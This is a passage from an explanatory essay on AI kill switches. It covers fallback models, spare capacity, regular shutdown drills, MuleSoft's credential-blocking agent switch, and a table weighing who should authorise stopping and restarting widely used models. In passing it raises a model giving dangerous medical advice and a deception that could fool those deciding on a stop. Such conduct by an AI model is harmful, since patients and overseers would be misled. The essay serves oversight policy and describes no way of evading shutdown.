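A fallback system makes stopping cheaper. If hospitals could switch to one, and an hour's stop cost $10 million instead of $200 million, the person in charge would need to be only about 17% sure of the danger to justify stopping.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have a way to leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function, without disrupting their business. Some technology companies also prepare for a political cutoff. Chavez reports that Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop its service. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cutoff but not prevent it, because US law overrides contracts.

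The AI Kill Switch Act mentions an earlier version of the same AI as one possible fallback. This works well if the fault is new, as it was when OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o. It helps less if both versions have the fault, which is likely when they share training data. A different developer's model is less likely to fail in the same way, but people may have to rewrite the instructions and software connected to it.

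The replacement also needs spare capacity. Suppose three developers each serve a third of all customers and each uses 80% of its computers. If one stops, the other two would need 120% of their capacity, so a sixth of all the work would go undone. To avoid this, each developer would have to keep a third of its computers free, which is expensive. Regulators could instead decide in advance which customers come first, so that hospitals keep their service while less urgent uses, such as making holiday videos, wait.

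Chavez suggests reducing service in stages, with a supervised handover, and keeping AI running for essential services such as health care even during a full cutoff. That is sensible when the cutoff is part of a dispute between friendly governments. But if the model is giving dangerous medical advice, hospitals especially should stop using it and continue treating patients with a different model or without AI.

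A fallback that nobody has used for a year may not work. Netflix addresses this problem in its own systems with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random during working hours so that engineers learn to build services that keep running when a server fails. The company with the database agent could stop its agent one day a month and have staff do the work by hand. It would lose some output, but staff would keep their skills and the company would learn how much a stop disrupts its work.

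### Who should hold the authority?

Many stops do not require the government or the developer. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how the switch blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says an agent cannot evade the order. The company with the database agent should be free to use such a tool on its own agent at any time.

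It is harder to decide who may stop a model that thousands of companies use. The table compares four arrangements, with ratings based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Who must authorise the stop | Risk of lockout | Risk of misuse | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | High if stopping loses a lot of money | One insider or executive may be enough | Seconds to minutes |
| Government alone | Moderate, since officials may lack information | High if the law sets few limits | Hours to days |
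| Developer and government together | High, since either can block a stop | Low, unless the same deception fools both | As slow as the slower one |
| Independent body | Moderate, since it may lack staff or access | Low while it stays independent | Hours to days |

The best case for leaving the decision to the developer is that it runs the model, sees problems first and can often choose a narrower remedy than a full stop. It can also act before an official has read the first report. But the developer loses revenue every hour the model is stopped, and it may lose customers to a rival whose model is still running.

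A government can order a stop that the developer does not want. It may also have secret intelligence about an attack. If it sees that several developers have the same problem, it can stop all their models together, so that no company suffers for being careful. Voters can remove a government that abuses this power, but only if they know about the abuse. The June order shows how a government can act quickly without telling the public why.

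Joint authorisation gives the best protection against a single corrupt or mistaken decision-maker, and it suits decisions that can wait. One 2024 proposal, summarised by Slashdot, would require several parties to approve risky AI training before it went ahead at a large scale. Joint authorisation is a poor choice for emergency stops, because a developer that wants to keep earning money could withhold its approval.

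An independent body's judgement of the danger would probably be more trustworthy, because the body would have no product to sell or election to win. The Atlantic Council proposes something close to this, with the danger assessed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that already tests leading models. The Commerce Department could restrict a model only on the basis of the centre's written finding. However, the centre is part of the Commerce Department, has no confirmed director and does not have enough money for the task. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with the centre if what they share can lead to a ban.

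These arrangements can be combined, because stopping and restarting carry different risks. The developer and the government could each be allowed to stop a model for three days. To extend the stop, the government would need a written finding from the independent body, and it could not order another three-day stop without new evidence. A developer that had stopped its own model over a minor fault could restart it alone. After a government order or a serious incident, both the developer and the independent body would have to approve the restart. If they disagreed, a court could decide, and the model would stay off until it did.
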